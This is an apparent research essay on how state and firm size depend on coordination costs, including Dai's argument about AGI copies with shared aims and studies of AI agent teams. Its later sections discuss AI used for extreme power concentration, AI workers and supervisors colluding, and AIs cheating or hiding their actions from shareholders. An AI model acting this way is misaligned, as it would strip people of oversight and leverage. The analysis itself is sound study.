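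If states are arranged along a line, those far from the centre generally end up larger, because they are farther from foreign markets and need more trade at home. If trade becomes cheaper, existing borders can survive only if governing large states becomes easier too. Otherwise states shrink, and the pressure to shrink is greatest near the centre. Separatism is strongest on the side of a state closer to the rest of the world.

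Alesina and Spolaore expect democratization to lead to secessions, but in Li and Zhang's model, giving workers a say in the borders makes states larger or fewer. The results differ because Li and Zhang's workers gain cheaper goods from a larger state and bear none of the cost of governing it, whereas every citizen in Alesina and Spolaore's model suffers from an unsuitable policy. Alesina and Spolaore's assumption seems more realistic, because real workers often care a great deal about their country's language, religion and laws.

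Li and Zhang's model is useful for showing that cheaper trade and cheaper government push borders in opposite directions. They didn't test it on data, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that places lie along a line. When they replaced the line with an arbitrary network of places, they needed extra assumptions to get a single set of borders.

### What large and small countries look like

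If governments have large fixed costs, small countries should spend a larger share of their income on government. Alesina and Wacziarg (1998), in *Openness, Country Size and Government*, found that public consumption takes up a larger share of GDP in smaller countries. But Ram, in *Openness, country size, and government size*, used 41 years of data on more than 150 countries and found little sign of this after allowing for fixed differences between countries. That method mostly compares each country with itself as its population changes, so it leaves out the much larger differences in population between countries such as Luxembourg and India.

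The details of government spending also fit the theory poorly. According to the Independent Institute's reviewer, Alesina and Spolaore's figures show no statistically significant saving on defence in larger countries, although one would expect it. They do show a saving on schooling, where it is less expected because even a small country has many schools. Spending is an imperfect measure of cost, however, because a country that can buy defence more cheaply may decide to buy more of it.

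Rose (2006), in *Well-Being in the Small and in the Large*, looked for effects of population on 19 outcomes, including income, health, education, civil rights and the quality of government. The data covered up to 208 countries and territories at ten-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Rose estimated each relationship in three ways, which gave 57 results. Six were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance. The estimate for income implies that a country with twice the population is about 5% poorer, but it was significant in only one of the three versions.

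Larger countries aren't reliably more diverse. Rose found a link between population and religious diversity after controlling for other factors, but no consistent link with ethnic or linguistic diversity. India and Indonesia are diverse, but China and Japan, which also have large populations, are relatively homogeneous.

This is good evidence that people in large countries aren't much worse off because of their country's size. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if those countries grew, because borders may already reflect how well people get along. Spolaore compares countries to houses before modern heating. People in cold places built small houses because large ones were harder to heat, so a survey might find that large houses were no colder than small ones, even though enlarging a house would have made it colder. Similarly, a union of India and China would have about a third of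 the world's people, but its problems could be much worse than either country's are now.

The evidence that diversity itself causes problems is stronger. Alesina and colleagues cite several studies in which countries with more ethnic and linguistic divisions had weaker economies and worse governments. They blame part of Africa's economic trouble on colonial borders that ignored ethnic boundaries. Spolaore describes research by Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, who found that African ethnic groups divided between countries suffered longer and more devastating civil wars. A world state wouldn't divide any group between countries, but it would put every rival group under one government.

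Large populations also seem to make it harder to keep power in a few hands. In *Population and Politics*, Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) compared countries on measures such as federalism, the share of revenue that local governments raise, the size of the capital and checks on the executive. Power was more dispersed in larger populations in most of these tests, and in most of their comparisons of states and localities within the United States. They argue that larger populations are more diverse and trust a distant government less, so they demand limits on what it can do. They found no relationship between population and either inequality or long-term economic growth.

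If they are right, rulers of large countries pay for size partly by giving up control.

But the evidence doesn't support a general law that larger states disperse power. Five earlier studies of modern countries gave mixed results. Of their six tests, two linked dispersed power to population and four linked it to territory. Gerring and colleagues also note that before modern times large states usually had more concentrated power than small ones. Strong rulers conquered more people, who gave them more taxes and forced labour. A ruler who could again expand by force might not have to share power as governments of large countries do now.

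### Why diversity can protect a ruler

Opponents of the US Constitution argued in 1787 that such a large and varied republic was absurd. James Madison replied in *Federalist No. 10* that size and variety would protect the republic. In a small society, one group can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. A larger society contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to want the same thing. Even if it does, its members will find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison with each other."

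The difficulty that Madison hoped would protect minorities from an oppressive majority can also protect a despot from a majority with good reason to rebel. Suppose a domain contains several groups of equal size, each with a 20% chance of rebelling in any year, regardless of what the others do. The ruler can defeat any revolt by fewer than half of the groups.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one rebels | Chance that at least half rebel |
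|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3% |

The ruler of a large, diverse domain would face revolts almost every year but would seldom risk losing power. This protection depends on the groups having separate grievances. If one hated tax made them all rebel at once, the ruler's chance of being overthrown would be 20% however many groups there were. Madison's argument also relied on the difficulty of organizing across a large country, which telephones reduce.

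Small revolts can still be expensive, and a large group far from the capital may be strong enough to hold out alone. In *Population Size, Concentration, and Civil War*, Raleigh and Hegre (2009) studied where fighting took place in 14 Central African countries. Distance from the capital made only a moderate difference by itself, but fighting was especially common where large numbers of people were concentrated far from it, such as in the eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Diversity may keep such groups from taking over the whole state, but it may not make them easier to govern.

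### Letting provinces and people have different policies

Federalism reduces mismatch by letting provinces decide some matters themselves. In the first example, a single world state cost 26% of income, almost all of it from mismatch. Suppose provinces could settle the matters behind 80% of that mismatch, and the state sets up ten provincial governments that each cost 0.5% of the world's income.

| Part of the cost | Share of world income |
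|---|---|
| Central government | 1% |
| Mismatch over central policies | 5% |
| Provincial governments | 5% |
| Mismatch over provincial policies | 2% |
| Total | 13% |

The federation costs half as much as the unitary state but more than five independent states, which cost 10%. The largest gains come from moving the most divisive questions to the provinces. But Alesina and colleagues list defence, foreign policy, money, the legal system and redistribution between regions as policies that are hard to divide. A world government wouldn't need a foreign policy, but rich and poor regions could still disagree bitterly about redistribution.

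Provincial governments can also make secession easier, because they give a dissatisfied region its own leaders, officials and sometimes police. Spolaore mentions the American Civil War and the breakups of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union as cases in which federal institutions may have helped regions leave or try to. In one of his models, giving the provinces more power makes secession less attractive only if they already have a lot of it. In a centralized state, a little more autonomy can increase the desire to leave. The level at which more autonomy starts to discourage secession is lower where force has less influence on the outcome, so federalism should work best where people already settle disputes peacefully.

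Provinces help little when people who want different things live side by side. A government can instead apply different policies to different people in the same place. In India, for example, Hindus, Muslims and Christians have different laws on marriage and inheritance. The Ottoman Empire let religious communities run many of their own courts and schools. A state could go further and let each person choose a school curriculum, a pension plan or the language of official letters.

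Policies tailored to each person could in principle remove more mismatch than any division into provinces. To make a single world state the cheapest arrangement in the first example, they would have to reduce *ga* from 100% to less than 8%, assuming the tailoring itself cost nothing. In practice the government would have to learn what each person wanted, keep track of many different rules, and settle disputes between people who live under different ones, such as a divorcing couple of different religions.

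Some wants are about other people or the state as a whole, and tailoring policy can't satisfy these. Someone who thinks abortion is murder won't be content just because they don't have to have one themselves. People who want their nation to be independent may reject a foreign ruler even if he gives them every other policy they ask for.

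## The argument that advanced AI would remove the costs of size

Many of the costs described so far come from the limits of human officials, and AI systems doing the same jobs might not have those limits. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the risks of AI, argues that organizations could grow far larger than they are now with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can.

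### Dai's argument

Large firms have some advantages over small ones. For example, they can spread fixed costs over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that monopolies in different industries can gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other.

Suppose a steelmaker with no competitors spends $20 on the steel for each machine, and a machine maker with no competitors has no costs except steel. The number of machines sold is 100 minus the price in dollars. If the two firms are separate, the steelmaker does best by charging $60 for the steel in each machine. The machine maker then charges $80 per machine and sells 20, and the two firms make a combined profit of $1,200. A merged firm would count the steel at its true cost of $20, charge $60 per machine and sell 40, which would raise the profit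 to $1,600 and also leave customers better off.

Dai explains in four steps why firms stop growing anyway and how AGI would change this:

1. The cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, which eventually outweighs the advantages of size.
2. Most of this cost arises because people want different things.
3. AI workers that all tried to do what one person wanted would avoid that part of the cost.
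4. Firms run by such workers could therefore grow much larger. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

Some governments might then put all of their country's productive resources under one AGI, and Dai expects them to outcompete countries that refused.

Evidence is mixed on whether coordination costs grow faster than headcount. Yang and colleagues found that the number of managers grows more slowly than the number of staff, but Canbäck found that bureaucracy holds large firms back.

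The claim that most of the cost comes from differing aims is plausible, but Dai doesn't measure it. The costs he has in mind include audits, office politics, and deals that fail because one side can't trust what the other says. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to that buyer. But buyers who expect this will understate what it is worth to them, so the monopolist sets one price for everyone and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies of an AI with the same aims could tell each other the truth.

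How much larger firms could grow depends heavily on the share of coordination costs that comes from differing aims. Suppose economies of scale make output per worker grow as *N* to the power 0.1, where *N* is the number of workers, while the coordination cost per worker is *N* to the power 0.3, divided by 30. What remains per worker is then highest at 100,000 workers, when coordination uses up a third of output. If AI removed part of the coordination cost at every size, the best size would change like this:

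| Share of coordination cost removed | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| none | 100,000 |
| 50% | 3.2 million |
| 80% | 310 million |
| 90% | 10 billion |

The exponents are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether shared aims would remove half the cost or nine tenths of it. If the remaining cost per worker grew more slowly than output per worker, there would be no best size.

### What shared aims leave unsolved

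Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling for AGIs that all serve one person. But he pointed out that workers with the same aims can still know different things. In large companies, his difficulty had been understanding the company's large and complicated plan, not disagreeing with it. Explaining all of such a plan to everyone might take a great deal of effort, even if they all wanted it to succeed.

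Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A merged firm could let each division run like a separate company, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination would bring a clear gain. The firm wouldn't need to explain the whole plan to everyone, and should do at least as well as its divisions would on their own. Shah worried that divisions without outside competitors would have no one to measure themselves against. Dai answered that each could still keep its own accounts, so headquarters could close one that was losing money.

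By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims do more harm than the other problems. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly.

The garrison model from the section on slow messages shows why Dai's answer is strong. A governor who wants exactly what the ruler wants has a bias of zero, so the ruler can safely delegate every decision that depends only on local conditions. The governor gets these right no matter how far away the province is or how many provinces there are. For decisions that depend on several provinces at once, such as where to send a single reserve army, someone would still have to combine information from those provinces.

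Shah also noted that Dai's argument might fail if the economy used many specialized AI systems, because their aims could conflict. Dai thought such conflicts would pressure firms to replace these systems with copies of a single AGI. Human organizations have to choose between hiring the best person for each job and hiring people who agree with one another. Copies of an AGI might be able to learn different jobs while keeping the same aims.

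*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an earlier post by Dai, suggests that even AIs with different aims could coordinate easily by merging into one agent that pursues a combination of their aims. But they would still have to bargain over how much weight each aim gets.

Firms could also coordinate more closely without merging. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Dai imagined a company that rents out its AGI as a chief executive and promises that all the firms that hire it will coordinate fairly. Ten such firms form 45 pairs that can cooperate easily, and 100 form 4,950, so each new customer makes the service more valuable to the others. The company that rents out the AGI could end up with great influence over firms it doesn't own.

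### Can copies pool what they know?

A later post, *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, goes further and argues that people need prices, contracts and markets because they can't share the contents of their minds. On this view, AIs could copy skills from one to another, so a unified AI would have no more use for internal trade than the two halves of a brain have for trading with each other.

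Several readers objected that copies doing different jobs would need different information. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so one copy can't take in everything that a million others have processed. If the copies instead learn by changing their *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned, they may become too different to exchange skills easily. One reader compared this to software, where it is easy to copy someone else's code but hard to make it work safely with your own.

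The post's author replied that copies could send each other summaries, and that most jobs require little special information, because people usually become competent at a new job within six months to three years. This is a fair point about skills, which change slowly, but it is weaker for news. The centre can't learn from a summary of last month's events in a province that a revolt began there this morning, and someone has to decide what to leave out of each summary before knowing what will matter.

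### Patel's fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company in which AIs do all the work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but enough copies of an AI version of him could. They could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, plan every product, check every code change and answer every customer. Patel thinks there would be no principal-agent problem, because every manager would work only for the company's profit.

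A central AI would also learn from everything its copies saw. Patel expects the copies to exchange internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication". In Williamson's model of control loss, the share of intentions that survives each link would then be close to 1, so even a very deep hierarchy would lose little. The main limit on management would be computing power, and Patel suggests that Google might find it worthwhile to spend $100 billion a year running the central AI.

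Patel relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because organizing work inside a company is often cheaper than arranging each task through the market. If AI makes internal organization much cheaper, firms should grow. But Patel doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. A company needs an outside test of its internal plans, which profits and losses now provide, and a very large company risks losing track of what its customers want.

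Patel also expects one principal-agent problem to get worse, because the AIs running the company would know almost everything about it while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

The essay shows what Dai's argument might look like in practice, but it is speculation rather than evidence. Patel gave it a 25% chance of being roughly right.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning would apply even if everyone shared the planner's aims. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have enough. Much of the information a board needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is about to leave half empty or which warehouse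 has spare stock. These facts change quickly, and people often can't put what they know into words.

Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world start using less of it. They don't need to know about the mine, and nobody has to collect reports on how badly each of them needs tin.

Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should usually decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig distinguish two reasons for this: local knowledge is hard to transfer, and no single mind could process all of it even if it were transferred. They expect advanced AI to weaken both reasons.

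### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat centralization as a question of who should own a firm's assets, because the owner decides how to use them in situations a contract doesn't cover. A small café chain with two local managers and a headquarters fits their model. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat.

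The three then divide the income according to what each adds, averaged over all six orders in which they could join the business (the Shapley value). In three orders, a manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone. In one, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the other two, the manager joins last and everyone works together, which brings in the same income whoever owns the cafés.

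The result depends on two numbers. The *coordination gain*, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of only one. *Local autonomy*, α, is the share of the one-café value that the manager could get alone, without headquarters. If a manager's extra effort is worth *v* with headquarters and one café, the part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is:

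if headquarters owns both cafés: λ*v* ÷ 6

if each manager owns a café: *v* ÷ 6 + α*v* ÷ 2

Central ownership gives managers more reason to work hard when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. Central ownership can still be better if the condition fails.

For example, suppose *v* is $60 and directing the cafés together doubles it, so λ is 2.

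| Local autonomy (α) | Coordination gain needed | Reward if headquarters owns | Reward if managers own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | $20 | $10 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | $20 | $16 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | $20 | $25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | $20 | $40 |

A café manager works harder under central ownership if they could do little without headquarters, but harder as the owner if they could run the café almost as well alone.

This changes if each café is useless without know-how that only its manager has. If headquarters works with only one manager, it then gains nothing from owning the second café, because that café can't operate without the other manager. The reward under central ownership drops from $20 to $10 in every row. As long as α is above zero, the managers should own the cafés no matter how large λ is, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

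If AI turns the managers' know-how into data, headquarters can own the know-how along with the cafés, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales records. AI can also study records of experts' work to learn skills that the experts find hard to explain.

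In this model, AI removes an obstacle to central ownership, but whether central ownership is better still depends on how much there is to gain from coordination. AI may also make decentralization practical where it wasn't before, if it gives local managers the expertise of headquarters.

### How much the centre can handle

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership is then better if:

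λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

With α at 0.2, the coordination gain has to be at least this large:

| Cafés | Cafés headquarters can process | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12 |

Control depends on the share of the domain that the centre can handle, so the centre's capacity has to grow as fast as the domain. This was very hard for a human ruler, but an AI's capacity depends largely on its computing power. If each new province yields enough to pay for the computing needed to watch it, the cost of watching grows only in proportion to the domain. In the share-of-resources test, *b* would then be about 1 for this part of the cost.

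Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that by 2025 AI models could process up to a couple of thousand pages at once. That is about one page for each of Qing China's 1,500 counties. Models can also search much larger collections for the pages they need, but only when it is clear what to look for.

The model assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same amount no matter which cafés a headquarters links together. But a café in Lima and one in Oslo might gain almost nothing from joint management. The gain probably shrinks as a domain takes in places that have little to do with each other. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect AI to make firms more centralized, but a weaker reason to expect a single firm to run everything.

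### Early evidence and reasons for decentralization

Some companies centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

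Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more than others.

This is decent evidence that information technology helps some firms grow, but it is little evidence about control. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and the firms that invested in technology grew mainly in sales rather than in staff. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them more information. Only one of the examples involves AI that makes decisions itself. In 2025 Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop, which failed to make a profit, though models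 have become much more capable since then.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local:

- AI may handle unusual cases badly because it has seen few examples of them. People may also remain better at reading faces or noticing things that no sensor records.
- Even in an economy run by AIs, contracts can't cover every situation, so AIs far from headquarters may need the authority to deal with surprises. Some decisions also have to happen faster than a signal can reach the centre and return.
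- Governments may break up monopolies, restrict the pooling of data or require a licensed person to make certain decisions. People may simply want a human judge or pilot.

They expect the first two to matter less as AI improves, though local decisions may remain valuable in turbulent times. Laws and human preferences could last much longer, because they don't depend on whether central control is efficient.

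### From running a firm to ruling people

What works for a firm may not work for a state. A firm's workers have agreed to work for pay and can leave if they dislike it, but many of a ruler's subjects never agreed to be ruled, and some would like to get rid of the ruler. Dai's argument covers disagreements among those who work for the ruler, but subjects' aims would still differ from the ruler's.

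In the earlier example from Sng's model of tax collection, corrupt officials in the large domain took 25% of output and left the ruler 15%. If loyal AIs collected the taxes, the ruler could take the whole 40% in a domain of any size, but the peasants would still revolt if the ruler took more.

A ruler's savings would therefore depend on what share of the control cost comes from supervising the ruler's own agents. In the first section's example with *b* at 1.5, controlling 8 billion people took 141% of their resources. If four fifths of this came from supervising agents, perfectly loyal agents would reduce the total to 28%. If only one fifth did, the total would still be 113%, more than the whole world produces.

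Subjects can also hide what they know. Walmart can learn what its customers want from their purchases because they have no reason to buy things they don't want. But a farmer who expects the state to seize grain has good reason to hide it, and rebels will try to avoid phones and cameras. AI can find them by combining many small clues, but they will adapt, so Hayek's problem of gathering dispersed knowledge is harder to solve when people try to keep their knowledge from the centre.

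AI could also make resistance less effective. *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could progressively replace the people whom those in power now need, producing states that don't answer to their citizens. Rulers have had to worry about strikes, tax evasion and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs did the work and the policing, subjects could no longer threaten to withhold their labour. They could still sabotage power stations and data centres, which rulers would depend on more than ever.

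Opponents could use AI as well. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI could help groups negotiate, share sensitive information safely and hold each other to account. This could remove one thing that protects the ruler of a large, diverse domain, which is the difficulty its groups have in acting together. In the earlier example with 20 groups, the yearly risk of a revolt large enough to overthrow the ruler rose from 0.3% to 20% if all the groups acted together. A ruler could respond by controlling which AI systems people may use.

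A 2026 post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, argues that a company or government could become dominant if it gained power faster than others could recognize the threat and unite against it. Napoleon and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but their enemies eventually formed coalitions. The post suggests that AI would make very large organizations workable because AIs interact so quickly. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that speed also helps AIs from different developers work together. Shared aims, however, would favour a single power over a coalition, because they help copies of one AI coordinate with each other more than with outsiders.

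Limits on the size of firms need not limit how much AI does in total. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses AGI's effect on the economy, and a reader suggested in response that meetings and management might make production more expensive at a large scale. Byrnes replied that if one firm became too bureaucratic, others could produce the same thing more cheaply, so the market could keep growing. This doesn't help a world ruler, because a hundred independent states wouldn't be a single domain, even if they could govern the world's people more cheaply than one state.

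Dai and Shah also disagreed about whether competition would push countries towards central control. Shah thought laws would keep companies from merging without limit, and that the greater danger was a government its people could no longer control. He also doubted that inefficient countries would disappear if there were no war. Dai replied that they would lose wealth and bargaining power until their opinions hardly counted. He conceded that many intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, which is a warning against relying on theory. Dai later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power in a way that has no good solution.

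Central control could make a country richer without making it dominant. If several countries adopted equally good AI, each might govern itself more efficiently, but none would gain an advantage over the others. To dominate the others, a country would also need a lead in AI or in the resources to run it.

A power that ruled the whole world would escape some of the limits that firms face. It could repeal competition laws and rules that require humans to make decisions. But it would lose the outside test that Patel thinks a large company needs, because it would have no competitors to compare its results with.

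### What "shared aims" has to mean

Dai's argument requires the AI copies to want the same outcome for the whole organization, even when it means closing their own department or shutting themselves down. Being copies doesn't guarantee this, because two copies that each want their own department to succeed have identical instructions but conflicting aims, like two ambitious officials. A reader of the 2026 post noted that copies could want the same outcome either because they hold the same values or because they all accept orders and corrections from the same superior.

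The copies' aims also have to stay fixed as the copies gain experience. An AI governor that spent ten years in a distant province might interpret its instructions differently from one at the capital. If so, the centre would again have to monitor its governors, or regularly replace them with fresh copies that lacked their local knowledge.

Copies also need some way to recognize each other, because an enemy could alter a copy or build an AI that imitates one. A reader of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* warned that an AI that learned to cheat would also try to cheat other AIs. If copies have to verify every message before acting on it, some of the old monitoring costs return.

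Finally, the copies' shared aims have to be the ruler's. Otherwise the ruler has the same problem as Patel's shareholders, who can't tell what the AIs running their company are doing. Collusion would also be easier than in Tirole's model of bribed supervisors. If AI workers and AI supervisors shared a wrong aim, the workers wouldn't need to offer a bribe, and a reward for reporting them might not tempt the supervisors. A ruler could give some AIs different aims to get them to report on the others, but that would bring back some of the conflicts that shared aims were supposed to remove.

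## What tests of AI agent teams show about coordination costs

Companies already run teams of AI agents that are all copies of one model working towards the same goal. These agents are far weaker than the AGI Dai had in mind, but experiments on them are a first test of his claim that shared aims would remove most of the cost of coordination. The copies still duplicate work, miss each other's messages and leave problems for others to fix, but some very large teams have succeeded on work that suited them.

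### How a team of AI agents works

An *AI agent* is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and reads the result before picking the next one. A team is several agents running at once. Each has its own *context*, the limited text it can take into account, including its instructions, its work so far and the messages it has received. Agents can't see each other's contexts, so they learn what another agent has discovered only by reading a message or a shared file.

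Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used a typical team of nine agents. One acted as project manager, split a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders couldn't message each other but worked in the same folder. In other designs, the agents discuss the work as equals, or each works alone and a final step combines their answers.

### When a team beats a single agent

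Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of small team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. Teams and single agents had the same total reasoning budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by reasoning more. The table shows the two types of task with the most extreme results, and scores are relative to a single agent's. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

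| Team design | Turns, compared with one agent | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone | 1.6 times | +57% | −70% |
| Agents discuss as equals | 3.6 times | +75% | −42% |
| Coordinator directs the others | 3.8 times | +81% | −50% |
| Coordinator plus discussion | 6.2 times | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings, and a coordinator combines their findings. The Minecraft task was to craft an item, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it spent much of its budget on messages between agents.

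Across all six types of task, the average team did about as well as a single agent (0.3% worse). Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain.

Supervision limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated, from the extra work that errors caused, that teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less. Teams whose agents worked separately failed 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for teams with a coordinator and 53% for single agents.

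Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

On this curve, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. The exponent of 1.724 is above the threshold of about 1.45 at which control would use up a whole world's resources in the first section's example. But the curve is a poor guide to large teams, because no team had more than nine members and the data mix designs that communicate in different ways. Even with three agents, those working alone took 11 turns, while those who discussed the work took 26. Each trial also allowed only about 4,800 *tokens* of reasoning (a token averages about three quarters of an English word), which left little room for both work and conversation.

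*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises with the number of agents and then falls, and that the best number depends on the task. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent don't measure how well or how fast a team did the job, so this result doesn't show that eight is the best size.

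### Whether coordination takes a growing share

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. All were copies of the model and shared a message board. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

They compared this with two simple formulas. Let *n* be the number of agents and *c* the share of an agent's time that one line of communication takes up:

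if everyone talks to everyone: share = *c* × (*n* − 1)

if agents report through a hierarchy: share = 2*c* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

For example, with *c* at 15%:

| Agents | Everyone talks to everyone | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 9 | 120% | 27% |
| 1,000 | far over 100% | 30% |

The measurements fitted the hierarchy formula well and the other formula badly. In a hierarchy, the share of time spent on coordination levels off at 2*c*, so it would be about the same for a very large team as for a medium-sized one. In the share-of-resources test, *b* would be about 1. With *c* at 15%, an agent with one superior and five subordinates spends 90% of its time communicating, so a larger team needs more layers. Orders can still lose accuracy at each layer, and the formula leaves this out because it counts only time.

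Each specialist also wrote less code in larger teams. Total code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Zarov and colleagues warn that part of this shortfall may come from leaving the chief executive out of the count. Lines of code are also a rough measure of output. The clearest benefit of teams was speed, since they reached about the same average scores as a single agent that produced as many tokens, in about a third of the time.

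Coordination costs depend on how agents communicate as well as how many there are. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and file operation in 1,902 runs of coding teams. In one task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to piece it together. The average number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. When eight-agent teams had to use shared files instead of messages, they produced about 42% less text, because an agent can write a file once for everyone to read.

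In another task, agents handled successive steps of a calculation. Teams of four sent 21 messages on average, and teams of eight and sixteen both averaged 47. Agents in the largest teams had mostly stopped writing to individuals and instead addressed everyone at once. This is good evidence that the number of messages doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs of agents. The message count understates the burden of coordinating a large team, though, because a message to everyone in a team of sixteen takes up space in the contexts of fifteen other agents.

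### Work that divides and work whose parts interact

Suppose 100 agents each search for a proof on their own, with no need to communicate, and each has a 2% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Now suppose the agents each design one of a machine's 100 connected parts, and each has a 2% chance of making a mistake that stops the machine. It works only if all 100 get their part right, and the chance of that is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

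In a test by Destefanis and Aste, an eight-step program for calculating invoices worked in nine runs out of ten when two or four agents shared the steps, but failed in all ten when eight agents had one step each. The agent that calculated the tax had instructions to pass on an unrounded figure, and the agent that produced the invoice had instructions to round everything once at the end. They disagreed about when to round, and the teams discussed it in every run without settling it. Dividing a chain of steps among more agents creates more boundaries where such disagreements can happen.

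Planning seems easier to divide among agents than coding. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent had up to 16 cheaper helpers. When the helpers planned, scores kept improving as more were added. Two helpers raised scores by 3.2% over a single agent, and 16 raised them by 7.1%. When the helpers wrote or checked code, the benefit stopped growing at four helpers. This is probably because a lead can pick the best of 16 plans, but 16 pieces of code have to work together.

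Zarov and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. The exponent for code output was 0.66 when a task allowed many approaches and 0.31 when it had a fixed answer or specification. Training made their teams less likely to divide a program among agents. The share of opening plans that gave each component to a different agent fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

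Copies have a particular weakness at independent work, because they may all try the same thing. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and in some teams that number has a hard ceiling. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* agents' estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

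effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, and 10,000 agents are worth just under 5.

Copies of a model can also fail to divide up work because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests between options to complete eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs when every agent saw the same information. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving the whole group the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers probably helped because they gave identical agents a reason to choose differently. This remedy takes almost no effort, but it didn't work for every model. Haiku's agents all made the same choice in every condition.

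### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

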